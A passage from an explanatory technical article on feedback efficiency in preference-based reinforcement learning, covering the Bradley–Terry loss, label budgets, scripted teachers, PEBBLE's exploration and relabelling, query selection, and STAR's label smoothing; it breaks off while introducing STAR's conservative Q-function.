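# Feedback efficiency in preference-based reinforcement learning: PEBBLE and the methods that try to get more from each label

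## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons, and what a label budget is

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program, typically one that controls a robot or plays video games, when nobody can write down a formula for what it should do. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such answers, a neural network can learn to score any behaviour, and the program practises until its scores are high. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily specify or demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Each answer takes human time, so researchers compare methods largely by how much they achieve with a fixed number of answers.

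### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learner, or *agent*, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives a *state*, which for a simulated robot consists mostly of positions and velocities. Its *policy*, a rule that maps states to actions, then picks an *action*, such as a set of motor torques. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

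return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), whose algorithm much of the later work builds on, sets it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms do this by learning a *Q-function*, an estimate of the return if the agent takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards. The Q-value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the agent's next action in the next state. Training reduces the difference between the two sides, so a wrong reward at one step also distorts the Q-values of the steps that lead up to it.

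*On-policy* algorithms learn only from experience that the current policy has just produced, then discard it. *Off-policy* algorithms store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a Q-function and a policy together and adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. Reusing old experience greatly reduces the amount of interaction needed with the environment. But when the reward model keeps changing, the buffer holds rewards from outdated versions of it, so PEBBLE recomputes them.

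### Why people compare clips

Learning from human ratings and rankings is older than deep learning, but earlier systems handled much simpler problems, some of them with rewards that were linear in hand-coded features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the features with neural networks. They trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 answers per task, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. In their loop, which is still the usual one, the agent acts, someone compares clips of its behaviour, the reward model trains on the answers, and the agent trains on the updated model.

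Each clip is a *segment*, a run of consecutive states and actions. The *teacher* is whoever compares the segments, and a *label* is the teacher's answer for one pair, which can be that the first segment is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark a pair as impossible to compare, and discarded those pairs.

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, though they report this from experience and give no measurements. To test scores without human inconsistency, they trained one version of their reward model to predict the exact total reward of each segment. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scale of rewards varies so much that predicting it becomes a hard regression problem. On Atari, where they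 clipped the rewards and so removed most of the variation in scale, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

Experiments also support comparing clips rather than single frames. Christiano's team needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and very short clips saved little time because raters first had to understand the situation. The team settled on clips of one to two seconds, which people judged in three to five seconds on average. Lee and colleagues also found that segments worked better than single steps when they varied segment length in PEBBLE on a four-legged walking task.

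### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A comparison contains no number, so the method needs a rule that connects numbers to choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that closely resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. The reward model gives every state and action a number. Write S(A) for the sum of those numbers over segment A. The probability that the teacher prefers A to B is then

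P(A ≻ B) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(S(B) − S(A)))

The second form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give a probability of one half, just as two chess players with equal ratings have equal chances of winning.

To fit the reward model, an optimiser adjusts the network until these probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

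loss = −[ y(A) ln P(A ≻ B) + y(B) ln P(B ≻ A) ]

Here the label (y(A), y(B)) is (1, 0) if the teacher prefers A, (0, 1) if the teacher prefers B, and (½, ½) for a tie.

Suppose the reward model's predicted rewards sum to 3 for segment A and 1 for segment B. The model then gives A a probability of exp 3 / (exp 3 + exp 1), or about 0.881, of being preferred. The loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.13 if the teacher prefers A and −ln 0.119 = 2.13, about 17 times as much, if the teacher prefers B. If the teacher labels the pair a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 1.13, and training can lower it only by bringing the sums closer together.

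A label produces a larger correction when the model had assigned it a lower probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted reward at each step of the preferred segment is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model had assigned to the teacher's choice. Training therefore pushes the predicted reward up at each step of the preferred segment, and down with equal strength at each step of the other. In the example, the strength of this push is 0.12 if the teacher chooses A and 0.88 if the teacher chooses B.

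If two segments have the same length, adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes both sums equally and leaves the probabilities in the formula unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards to a mean of zero before training the agent on them.

### How little one label contains

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. Allowing ties raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The 1,400 either-or answers that Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE at most on walking and running tasks therefore hold no more than 175 bytes. In practice they hold less, because an answer carries a full bit only when the model considers both choices equally likely. With the probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 above, assuming they are accurate, the expected information is about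 half a bit. This is why many methods look for pairs on which the reward model is unsure.

The label also covers a whole segment. PEBBLE's segments on the walking and running tasks are 50 steps long, so one label on a pair has to inform 100 predicted rewards. Suppose a robot walks well, stumbles at step 30 and recovers, and the teacher prefers the other clip. The loss pushes down the predicted rewards of all 50 steps equally, including those where the robot walked well. The reward model can isolate the stumble only through other labels, in which similar good steps appear in winning segments, and through a neural network's tendency to give similar states similar values. With few labels, there are few such comparisons to learn from.

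Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, also note that a binary comparison doesn't record how large the reward difference is or how it is distributed over time. They nevertheless prove that an agent can approach the best possible policy with one bit of feedback per round. The proof assumes that the teacher compares two whole episodes that begin from the same state, and that the rewards and the environment's dynamics satisfy strong smoothness conditions. Because the guarantee is about what happens as the number of rounds grows, it is of little use to someone training a neural network with 400 labels.

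### Label budgets and feedback efficiency

The *label budget* is the total number of labels a method may use in one training run. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 on walking and running tasks, and 2,500 to 50,000 on robot-arm tasks. Christiano's team recorded that people took three to five seconds per label. At that rate, 1,400 labels take between 70 minutes and two hours, and 50,000 take 42 to 69 hours without breaks.

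Collecting the whole label budget at the start of training can fail because the agent reaches new states as it improves, and the reward model may be badly wrong about states that no early clip contained. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all labels at the start, some of their agents for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Methods therefore collect labels throughout training, so the reward the agent trains on keeps changing.

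*Feedback efficiency* is how well the agent performs for a given label budget. Researchers measure it by training the same method with several budgets and plotting performance against the number of labels. They can then compare methods by their performance with, say, 400 labels, or by the number of labels each needs to reach a given level, and the two comparisons may favor different methods. Feedback efficiency differs from *sample efficiency*, which is how well the agent performs for a given number of steps in the environment. A simulator can supply millions of steps with no human present, so an algorithm may need few labels but many steps, or the reverse.

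Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the human cost further would soon bring diminishing returns. Their estimate assumes that people without special training can give the labels cheaply. Their conclusion is much weaker for a robot-arm task that needs ten times as many labels, or for one where only an expert can tell which clip is better. *UBP2* (2026), a paper on a method that plans with a learned model of the environment, lists efficiency in human feedback as a continuing challenge.

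### The benchmarks, and a program in place of the person

Two collections of simulated tasks supply most of the evidence. From the first, the DeepMind Control Suite, preference-based methods mostly use Cheetah and Walker, which are flat two-legged bodies, and Quadruped, a four-legged body with 12 motor commands per step. *dm_control* (2020) defines the rewards in the suite's benchmark tasks to lie between 0 and 1 at every step. Cheetah earns reward in proportion to its forward speed, up to a maximum at 10 metres per second. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the score, an undiscounted return, runs from 0 to 1,000. A score of 1,000 is usually out of reach, but anything below 800 is certainly short of the best possible. Episodes never end early. If an episode stopped whenever the robot fell, the ending would give the agent information about falling without any label, so Christiano's team had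 to remove such endings from their own tasks.

Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Its reward adds up terms for reaching, grasping and placing, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) instead scores policies by *success rate*, the share of attempts that meet a criterion such as bringing the object within 5 centimetres of its goal, because the reward's value does not directly show how successful a policy is. An agent that hovers near the drawer handle can collect reward throughout an episode and still have a success rate of zero.

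Both collections are still used. *V-Simba* (2026) covers 18 Control Suite tasks, and *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses ten tasks from the third version of Meta-World.

In most experiments on these tasks, the labels come from a *scripted teacher* rather than a person. This short program has access to the benchmark's true reward, adds up that reward over each segment, and prefers the segment with the larger sum. The agent and the reward model receive only the resulting label. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two practical reasons for this in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods. Human answers are too slow for testing many candidate algorithms, and a known true reward lets researchers measure how well the agent did. A scripted teacher also lets them repeat each experiment ten times with different random seeds, as the PEBBLE and B-Pref experiments do.

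A scripted teacher is convenient, but it always prefers the segment with the higher reward sum. If two segments have sums of 3 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the lower one a 12% chance of being preferred, while the scripted teacher never picks it. It also never picks the lower segment when the sums are 3.00 and 2.99, a difference that a person watching two clips would hardly notice. It can even rank two failed attempts at opening a drawer by which gripper came slightly closer to the handle. Its answers depend on the exact reward function, so researchers who revise a task's reward also change the teacher. B-Pref adds scripted teachers that make mistakes, skip questions or declare ties, but the error-free one is the common default.

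Results need a point of comparison, and the usual one is the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward. For PEBBLE that is SAC with the benchmark's own numbers in place of the learned ones. The gap between the two curves isolates what the detour through labels costs, apart from any weakness of SAC itself. In the B-Pref experiments, Lee and colleagues turned the comparison into a ratio for the Control Suite:

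normalised return = average return with learned reward / average return with true reward

A value of 1 means that learning from labels lost no performance compared with training on the true reward. On Meta-World they kept the plain success rate. The PEBBLE paper treats the true-reward curve as an upper bound, which holds only roughly. With 1,400 synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues did slightly better on their robot tasks than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to reward later. A top score also doesn't always mean behaviour that a person would choose. When Lee and colleagues trained a Walker on the benchmark's own reward, it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

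## PEBBLE: exploration before the first label, and relabelling of past experience

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons (175 in a run with 700 labels) from an untrained policy with random weights, so these early clips mostly showed a robot twitching or falling. They also chose on-policy algorithms, which cope better with a changing reward. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores on its own, so that even the first clips show varied behaviour. It also learns off-policy, reusing its old experience, and the program recomputes the rewards in that experience after every change to the reward model.

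A training run has five steps:

1. The agent explores without labels, looking for states unlike those it has already visited. All its transitions go into the replay buffer.
2. The teacher answers M queries in a feedback session.
3. The optimiser fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
4. The program recomputes the reward of every transition in the replay buffer.
5. The agent acts and trains with soft actor-critic for K iterations. Then the run returns to step 2, until the label budget runs out. After that, the agent trains on the last reward model.

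M and K determine how long the budget lasts. In one of the B-Pref experiments on Walker, Lee and colleagues asked the teacher 100 queries every 20,000 steps. A budget of 1,000 labels then covers ten sessions, or about 200,000 steps. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would spend five to eight minutes on each session. The robot arm had smaller and more frequent sessions, such as 50 queries every 5,000 steps, which spreads 10,000 labels over a million steps. The team also tried sessions that start at twice the usual size and shrink, and sessions that start at half the size and grow. In most environments, neither schedule did much better than equal sessions.

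### Exploration before the first label

With no reward model yet, the agent needs some other reason to move. PEBBLE rewards it for raising the *state entropy*, a measure of how widely its visits spread over the possible states:

H(s) = −E[ log p(s) ]

Here p(s) is the density of visits around state s, and E is the average over the states that the agent visits. The entropy is high if the agent spreads its time over many states and low if it keeps returning to a few.

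In a continuous state space the agent can't count visits, because it almost never reaches exactly the same state twice. It can, however, measure how crowded the neighbourhood of a state is. Let d be the distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among N stored states. A ball of radius d around s then contains k of those N states, so the density is roughly

p(s) ≈ k / (N · c · dᴰ)

where D is the number of dimensions of the state and c is a constant from the formula for the volume of a ball. Taking the negative logarithm gives D log d plus a term that is the same for every state at a given moment. Without that term and the factor D, what remains is the exploration reward:

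r_int(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s. For a posture that the robot has often been in, the distance might be 0.1 and the reward −2.3. For an unusual posture at a distance of 1.0, the reward is 0. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the distance adds the same amount, 0.69. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the very nearest also matters, since a robot's movement is smooth and the nearest stored state is often just the one from the step before.

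This reward doesn't depend on the task, so a Walker can earn as much by rolling onto its back in a new way as by standing up. The distance also combines positions and velocities in the simulator's units, so a wild swing of a leg may count for more than a change of posture. This hardly matters here, because exploration only has to provide clips that differ from each other. The reward model can learn about standing from a label if one clip in the query shows the robot briefly standing, but if both show it in a heap on the floor, the label only provides information about small differences between heaps.

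Exploration therefore saves labels, and it takes few steps. In B-Pref, PEBBLE's agents explored for 10,000 steps, which is ten episodes on the Control Suite.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had already identified poor early clips as a problem and addressed it by first training the agent to imitate a human player. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations did better with 1,100 labels than agents without them did with 6,800. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from preferences alone. Unlike demonstrations, PEBBLE's exploration doesn't require a person who can perform the task. It is unclear whether it could replace demonstrations in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, because the Control Suite tasks, where a robot gets some reward for moving slightly faster, are much easier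 to explore.

Later papers use this exploration phase outside PEBBLE or extend it. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) combines it with an on-policy algorithm, on the grounds that the policy has no guidance until it has a trained reward model. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a second kind of exploration to PEBBLE. After labelling starts, the agent receives a bonus wherever the learned reward is uncertain, so it keeps looking for unfamiliar behaviour while it learns the task.

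### Fitting three reward models

Each feedback session ends with supervised learning that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over all labels collected so far. Lee and colleagues train an *ensemble* of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ somewhat, especially for states that few labels cover. The agent trains on the average of their predictions.

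A tanh function keeps each network's predicted rewards between −1 and 1. Without a limit, the rewards could keep growing during training if the teacher makes no errors, and the Q-values would grow with them. This is because once a network ranks every labelled pair correctly, scaling up all its rewards lowers the loss further. With the limit, the predicted rewards of a 50-step segment sum to at most 50.

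The tanh gives the learned reward a different scale from the true one, which does no harm as long as the two rise and fall together. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues plotted both rewards over episodes by trained agents and found them reasonably well aligned. But these plots cover only the behaviour of a trained policy, so they can't rule out large errors in states that the policy no longer visits.

### Relabelling the replay buffer

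When the reward model is updated, the rewards stored in an off-policy algorithm's replay buffer become outdated. For example, a Walker may have so far only lain still or lunged onto its knees. The teacher has preferred the lunges, and the reward model gives them 0.5 per step. In the next session, the teacher prefers clips of upright steps to lunges, and the updated model gives lunges −0.3. The buffer still contains thousands of lunges with a reward of 0.5.

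Soft actor-critic samples its training examples at random from the whole buffer. If the buffer holds 80,000 transitions at the time of the session, those transitions still make up four fifths of it after another 20,000 steps. Without relabelling, the Q-function would therefore learn mostly from rewards that the latest labels have contradicted. An error of 0.8 at a single step is tolerable, but if the robot stays on its knees and the error recurs at every step, it adds up to 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80 in the Q-value.

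PEBBLE solves this by running every stored state and action through the new reward model after each session and overwriting the old rewards. Relabelling needs no additional labels or steps in the environment, only a pass of the buffer through three small networks. It also turns the transitions from the exploration phase, whose original rewards measured only novelty, into training data for the task.

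Relabelling mainly reduces how much the agent has to interact with the environment. An on-policy agent avoids outdated rewards by discarding old experience, so it has to collect more. An agent with relabelling can keep learning from old behaviour, even behaviour the teacher no longer prefers. Relabelling also helps when the number of labels is fixed, because each improvement in the reward model applies immediately to all the agent's stored experience. However, it doesn't directly correct the Q-function and the policy, which have learned from the old rewards and need further training.

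Relabelling had a precursor in the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, whose replay buffer stored no rewards. The reward model computed them from the stored observations. PEBBLE applied the same principle to continuous control with soft actor-critic and tested how much difference it makes.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The simplest way to choose queries is *uniform sampling*, which picks pairs of segments from the buffer at random. PEBBLE's two alternatives draw a larger batch of random pairs, score each pair by how uncertain the reward model is about it, and send only the highest-scoring pairs to the teacher. Christiano's team, for instance, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed.

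*Disagreement sampling* uses the ensemble. Each of the three networks gives its own probability that the teacher will prefer the first segment, and the score is the variance of those probabilities. *Entropy sampling* uses the probability p from a single network and scores the pair by the entropy of the predicted answer:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is the expected information in the label, which is highest when p is one half. It shares a formula with the state entropy of the exploration phase but is otherwise unrelated to it.

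An invented example shows how the scores can differ:

| Pair of clips | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Disagreement (variance) | Entropy of network 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar walks | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| A shuffle and a crawl | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| A walk and a fall | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |

If only one query is allowed, uniform sampling picks each of the three pairs a third of the time. Entropy sampling picks the two similar walks, and disagreement sampling picks the shuffle and the crawl. Neither entropy nor disagreement sampling picks the walk and the fall, whose label the networks can already predict.

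The two similar walks are a doubtful choice because all three networks agree that the clips are about equally good. They may well be right, and if so, the label will be essentially random and change little. For the shuffle and the crawl, at least one network must be badly wrong, and the label will help show which. *Information gain*, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, separates these cases. It is about 0.24 bits for the shuffle and the crawl, and less than 0.01 bits for each of the other pairs.

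Three networks give only a rough estimate of any such quantity. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common uncertainty-based score. Its own method instead samples many plausible reward models from a probability distribution over network parameters and uses them to compute the information gain. *UBP2* argues that scores of this kind largely ignore whether a pair contains any high-reward behaviour, and that they can only choose from the random batch, so the most informative pair in the buffer may never come up. The scores also ignore whether the agent still behaves as it does in the clips, a problem that PoLiCER, a later method, focuses on.

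### The comparison with Preference PPO

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with *Preference PPO*, their own version of the 2017 method, which replaces the original on-policy algorithms with the newer proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy. An error-free scripted teacher answered the queries for both methods, and they averaged every curve over ten runs. On Quadruped, Walker and Cheetah, they gave PEBBLE budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 labels, and deliberately gave Preference PPO larger budgets of 1,400 and 2,100.

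With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also outperformed Preference PPO on the robot-arm tasks, where both methods needed thousands of labels.

Soft actor-critic generally needs fewer steps than PPO even on the true reward, so each method has its own reference curve. But the comparison doesn't show which part of PEBBLE produces its advantage. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave exploration and disagreement sampling to every method, including the agents trained on the true reward. PEBBLE still beat Preference PPO in most environments, with especially large gains on the robot arm. The main remaining difference was off-policy learning with relabelling, which suggests that PEBBLE's advantage doesn't come from exploration alone.

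PEBBLE's ability to match training on the true reward depends on the number of labels as well as on a teacher that makes no mistakes. STAR, a later method, tries to reduce the drop in performance that comes with fewer labels.

### Which parts of PEBBLE make the difference

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also tested the parts one at a time on Quadruped, again with 1,400 labels. Adding relabelling to a version with neither part improved performance significantly. Adding exploration as well made the agent learn faster and raised its final score.

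Lee and colleagues attribute the second gain to the variety of the clips, which lets the teacher's answers shape a better reward. But the agent may also learn faster because it has already spent 10,000 steps trying out movements, even if its labels are no better. The test on Quadruped doesn't separate these two effects. Training a fresh policy on the reward model learned from the exploration clips could do so.

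Longer segments also beat single steps on Quadruped. A scripted teacher judges one step as easily as fifty, so the gain must come from how the reward model learns, probably because each label covers more states. The label budget ignores viewing time, which favours longer clips. With a human teacher, the extra time spent watching them would offset some of the gain.

The evidence on choosing queries is more mixed. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but did not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. B-Pref confirmed the advantage on Quadruped and also tested *coverage sampling*, which picks pairs as different from each other as possible. Coverage sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

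Earlier results were even less favourable. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks, and called it a crude approximation. Ibarz and colleagues went back to uniform sampling because uncertainty estimates from an ensemble gave no improvement on Atari and slowed the reward model's updates. *LEMUR* (2026), which studied agents that learn from several teachers with conflicting preferences, compared uniform sampling with an entropy sampler that chose from ten times as many pairs. Entropy sampling helped only modestly, and clip length mattered much more.

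Lee and colleagues tested whether uncertainty sampling wastes labels on near-ties. They gave PEBBLE 2,000 labels on Quadruped from a scripted teacher that declares a tie whenever two segments have similar rewards. Disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other schemes, but the agents trained with them still achieved higher returns. A tie is informative because it trains the reward model to give the two segments similar total rewards.

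People judge near-ties less reliably than either kind of scripted teacher, and may guess or take ten seconds to decide. Experiments with scripted teachers therefore probably overstate how much uncertainty sampling gains per minute of human time. The uncertainty scores take little compute, so using them on a task like Quadruped is still reasonable, but they matter less than relabelling and exploration.

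### Trials with people

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also trained agents with human labels, which they provided themselves. With 50 labels, they taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. With 200, they taught Quadruped to wave a front leg. They trained it to wave the left leg and, separately, the right, so the behaviour must have come from the labels rather than chance.

In another trial, the Walker that had earned the maximum score on one leg walked on both legs, in a more human-like way, after 200 labels from the authors. The scripted teacher would be useless here because its labels come from the same reward that produced the one-legged walk.

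At three to five seconds per answer, 50 labels take about three or four minutes and 200 take 10 to 17 minutes. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 labels for their Hopper backflip, also with the authors as teachers. Nobody ran the two methods side by side with the same teacher, and neither team measured the quality of the flips on a common scale, so these counts don't show that PEBBLE needs eighteen times fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues may have kept labelling for longer than necessary. The 50 labels also aren't comparable with the 1,400 in the benchmark runs, where the agent had to match the score of one trained on the true reward. Here it only had to do something that people would recognise on video as a backflip.

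The trials show that a person can get such behaviours from PEBBLE with a few minutes of answers and without writing a reward function, which no scripted experiment could have shown. They give little evidence of how often it would work or for whom. The authors knew how the reward model learns from comparisons, and could keep their answers consistent with a behaviour they had chosen themselves. A newcomer might reward height in one answer and rotation in the next. There is also no success rate, because there is no true reward to measure against, and a few videos don't show how many attempts failed.

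Christiano's team had gone further in this respect, though with only one run per task. For most of their robot tasks, contractors who had never seen the algorithm gave the labels after reading a short description of the goal. Depending on the task, their labels ranged from half as efficient as a scripted teacher's to equally efficient.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) tested PEBBLE with outside labellers. Five volunteers answered 400 queries about a robot arm that had to open a window, in batches of 20 every 10,000 steps. PEBBLE struggled, while a method that starts from a hand-written approximate reward learned faster and succeeded more often. PEBBLE may have struggled because it had too few labels, rather than because the volunteers made mistakes. Lee and colleagues had given it at least 2,500 labels on their robot-arm tasks, even with error-free answers. The interface also displayed each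 clip's total reward as a guide, so the answers weren't purely the volunteers' own judgement.

Researchers still often provide the human feedback in their own trials. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites Muslimani and Taylor's review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-based algorithms with people other than themselves.

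## STAR: what goes wrong when labels are few, and two corrections

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on Quadruped, Walker and Cheetah. In *STAR* (2025), Bai, Zhao and colleagues gave PEBBLE only 100 to 1,000 labels on the same three robots, and it averaged 70% of soft actor-critic's score. On three robot-arm tasks, it averaged 36%. They attribute the shortfall to two errors. The reward model *overfits*, fitting the few labelled pairs well but scoring other behaviour badly. The Q-function then *overestimates* actions that the faulty reward favours, and the agent pursues them. To correct the first error, STAR softens the labels, and to correct the second, it pulls the policy towards actions that the agent has already tried.

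### Why the reward model overfits

A budget of 100 labels covers at most 200 clips. At 50 steps each, that is 10,000 steps, or 1% of a million-step training run, and the reward model has to score the other 99% by generalising. Each of PEBBLE's reward networks has more than 100,000 weights, so many reward functions agree with all 100 answers. Suppose the faster Cheetah also lifted its front leg higher in most of the labelled pairs. The network can fit the answers using speed, leg height or a mixture of the two, and only more labels could distinguish between these.

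The loss adds to the problem because it has no point at which the fit is good enough. Write Δ for the gap S(A) − S(B) between the summed rewards of the preferred segment A and the other segment B. For the hard label (1, 0), the Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −ln P(A ≻ B) = ln(1 + exp(−Δ))

The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ, −1 / (1 + exp Δ), is negative for every Δ, so training keeps widening the gap between the two clips in a pair even when the network already ranks them correctly. The network can widen the gap using any feature that separates these particular clips, including the height of the leg.

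Bai and colleagues therefore call the objective unbounded. In their derivation, the model becomes certain of an answer only when the summed reward of the rejected segment goes to minus infinity. But their reward model, like PEBBLE's, uses tanh to keep each step's reward between −1 and 1, so the summed rewards of two H-step segments can differ by at most 2H, or 100 for their 50-step clips. They concede that the rewards do not become infinite, but object that the objective pushes them in that direction.

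Their objection holds for long clips, because a limit of 100 on the gap is too loose to prevent overconfidence. At a gap of 10, the model already gives the teacher's choice a probability of 99.995%, and the push towards a wider gap is about 11,000 times weaker than at a gap of zero. Training would nearly stall there, with the model far too confident and the gap still well below the limit. With single-step clips, the tanh would be enough, because the gap could not exceed 2 and the model could never give either answer a probability above about 88%.

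### How the error grows in the Q-function

Errors in the reward add up in the Q-value, as they do when stored rewards are outdated. If the reward model overrates the raised leg by 0.3 per step and Cheetah can keep its leg up, the Q-value of doing so is 30 too high. The error spreads to earlier steps through *bootstrapping*, the use of the next step's Q-value in the training target for the current one. The Q-value is 29.7 too high one step earlier and 27.1 too high ten steps earlier. The policy therefore starts to favour any route to the raised leg, even from states where the reward model is accurate.

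Bootstrapping causes overestimates even when the reward is correct. The target uses the estimate for the policy's next action, and the policy is trained to choose the action with the highest estimate. If five actions are all worth 10 and the network's estimates are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the average estimate is right, but the target uses the 12. The estimates are least reliable for actions missing from the replay buffer, because the network has to extrapolate. Soft actor-critic and TD3, the algorithm that STAR builds on, both train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate in the target, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

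In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that overrates an action tends to discover the mistake, because it tries the action, gets a poor reward from the environment and lowers its estimate. With a learned reward, the agent tries the action and the same faulty reward model gives it another high score. Experience corrects the agent's expectations about where the action leads, but only a new label can correct the learned reward. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on an earlier version of the method, calls this *confirmation bias*. The teacher can partly correct the error while labels remain, because an agent that keeps raising its leg also fills the buffer with clips that the teacher may reject, but any error left after the last label stays.

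### Softer labels

STAR replaces the hard label (1, 0) with (1 − ε, ε) and leaves ties at (½, ½). The technique is known as *label smoothing*, and the 2024 preprint used that name. In the later paper, Bai and colleagues call it preference margin regularization. The loss becomes

loss = (1 − ε) ln(1 + exp(−Δ)) + ε ln(1 + exp Δ) = ln(1 + exp(−Δ)) + εΔ

The last form is the old loss plus a charge of ε for every unit of gap. Its derivative is P(A ≻ B) − (1 − ε), which is zero when the model gives the teacher's choice a probability of exactly 1 − ε. The best gap is therefore

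Δ* = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

The best gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, for ε = 0.1, and ln 19, or about 2.9, for STAR's default of ε = 0.05. Spread over 50 steps, a gap of 2.9 is only about 0.06 per step.

| Gap Δ | Loss, hard label | Loss, ε = 0.05 | Loss, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.227 | 0.327 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.199 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.257 | 0.507 |
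| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

"Margin" is a slightly misleading word here. In a support vector machine, a classic method for separating two classes of data, the margin is a minimum, and wider separation is not penalized. Here 2.9 is a target, so the loss also penalizes wider gaps. The target is the same whether a walk is compared with a fall or with a slightly slower walk.

The network can't always meet these targets. If the teacher prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the three gaps can't all be 2.9, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when the gaps are about 2.3, 2.3 and 4.6. These gaps preserve the teacher's order, but their sizes depend partly on which pairs the teacher compared.

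A label of (0.95, 0.05) is also the average answer of a teacher who picks the wrong clip 5% of the time. The scripted teacher in these experiments makes no mistakes, so smoothing must help for some other reason. It must change how the model ranks behaviours, presumably by reducing the influence of accidental features such as the leg. Smaller rewards alone wouldn't explain the benefit, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

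Bai and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They plotted the learned reward against the true one over episodes of Cheetah and of a robot arm opening a window. With smoothing, the learned reward fluctuated less and followed the true one more closely. Like the similar plots for PEBBLE, these cover only the behaviour of a trained policy.

Even ε = 0.01 improved the agents noticeably, while large values made them worse. The best ε was smaller on Quadruped (1,000 labels) and on sweeping an object into a hole (4,000 labels) than on tasks with 100 labels. The STAR paper attributes this to overfitting becoming less severe as labels accumulate. In the 2024 preprint, Bai and colleagues had instead linked small values to harder tasks. Their harder tasks also received more labels, so these results fit both explanations. The best ε for a new task isn't known in advance, although 0.05 seems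 a reasonable start.

### A Q-function that trusts only tried actions

STAR trains an additional, *conservative* Q-function to counter overestimates that come from bootstrapping, which smoothing does not address. This Q-function is trained on the same learned rewards, and its targets use only actions from the replay buffer.

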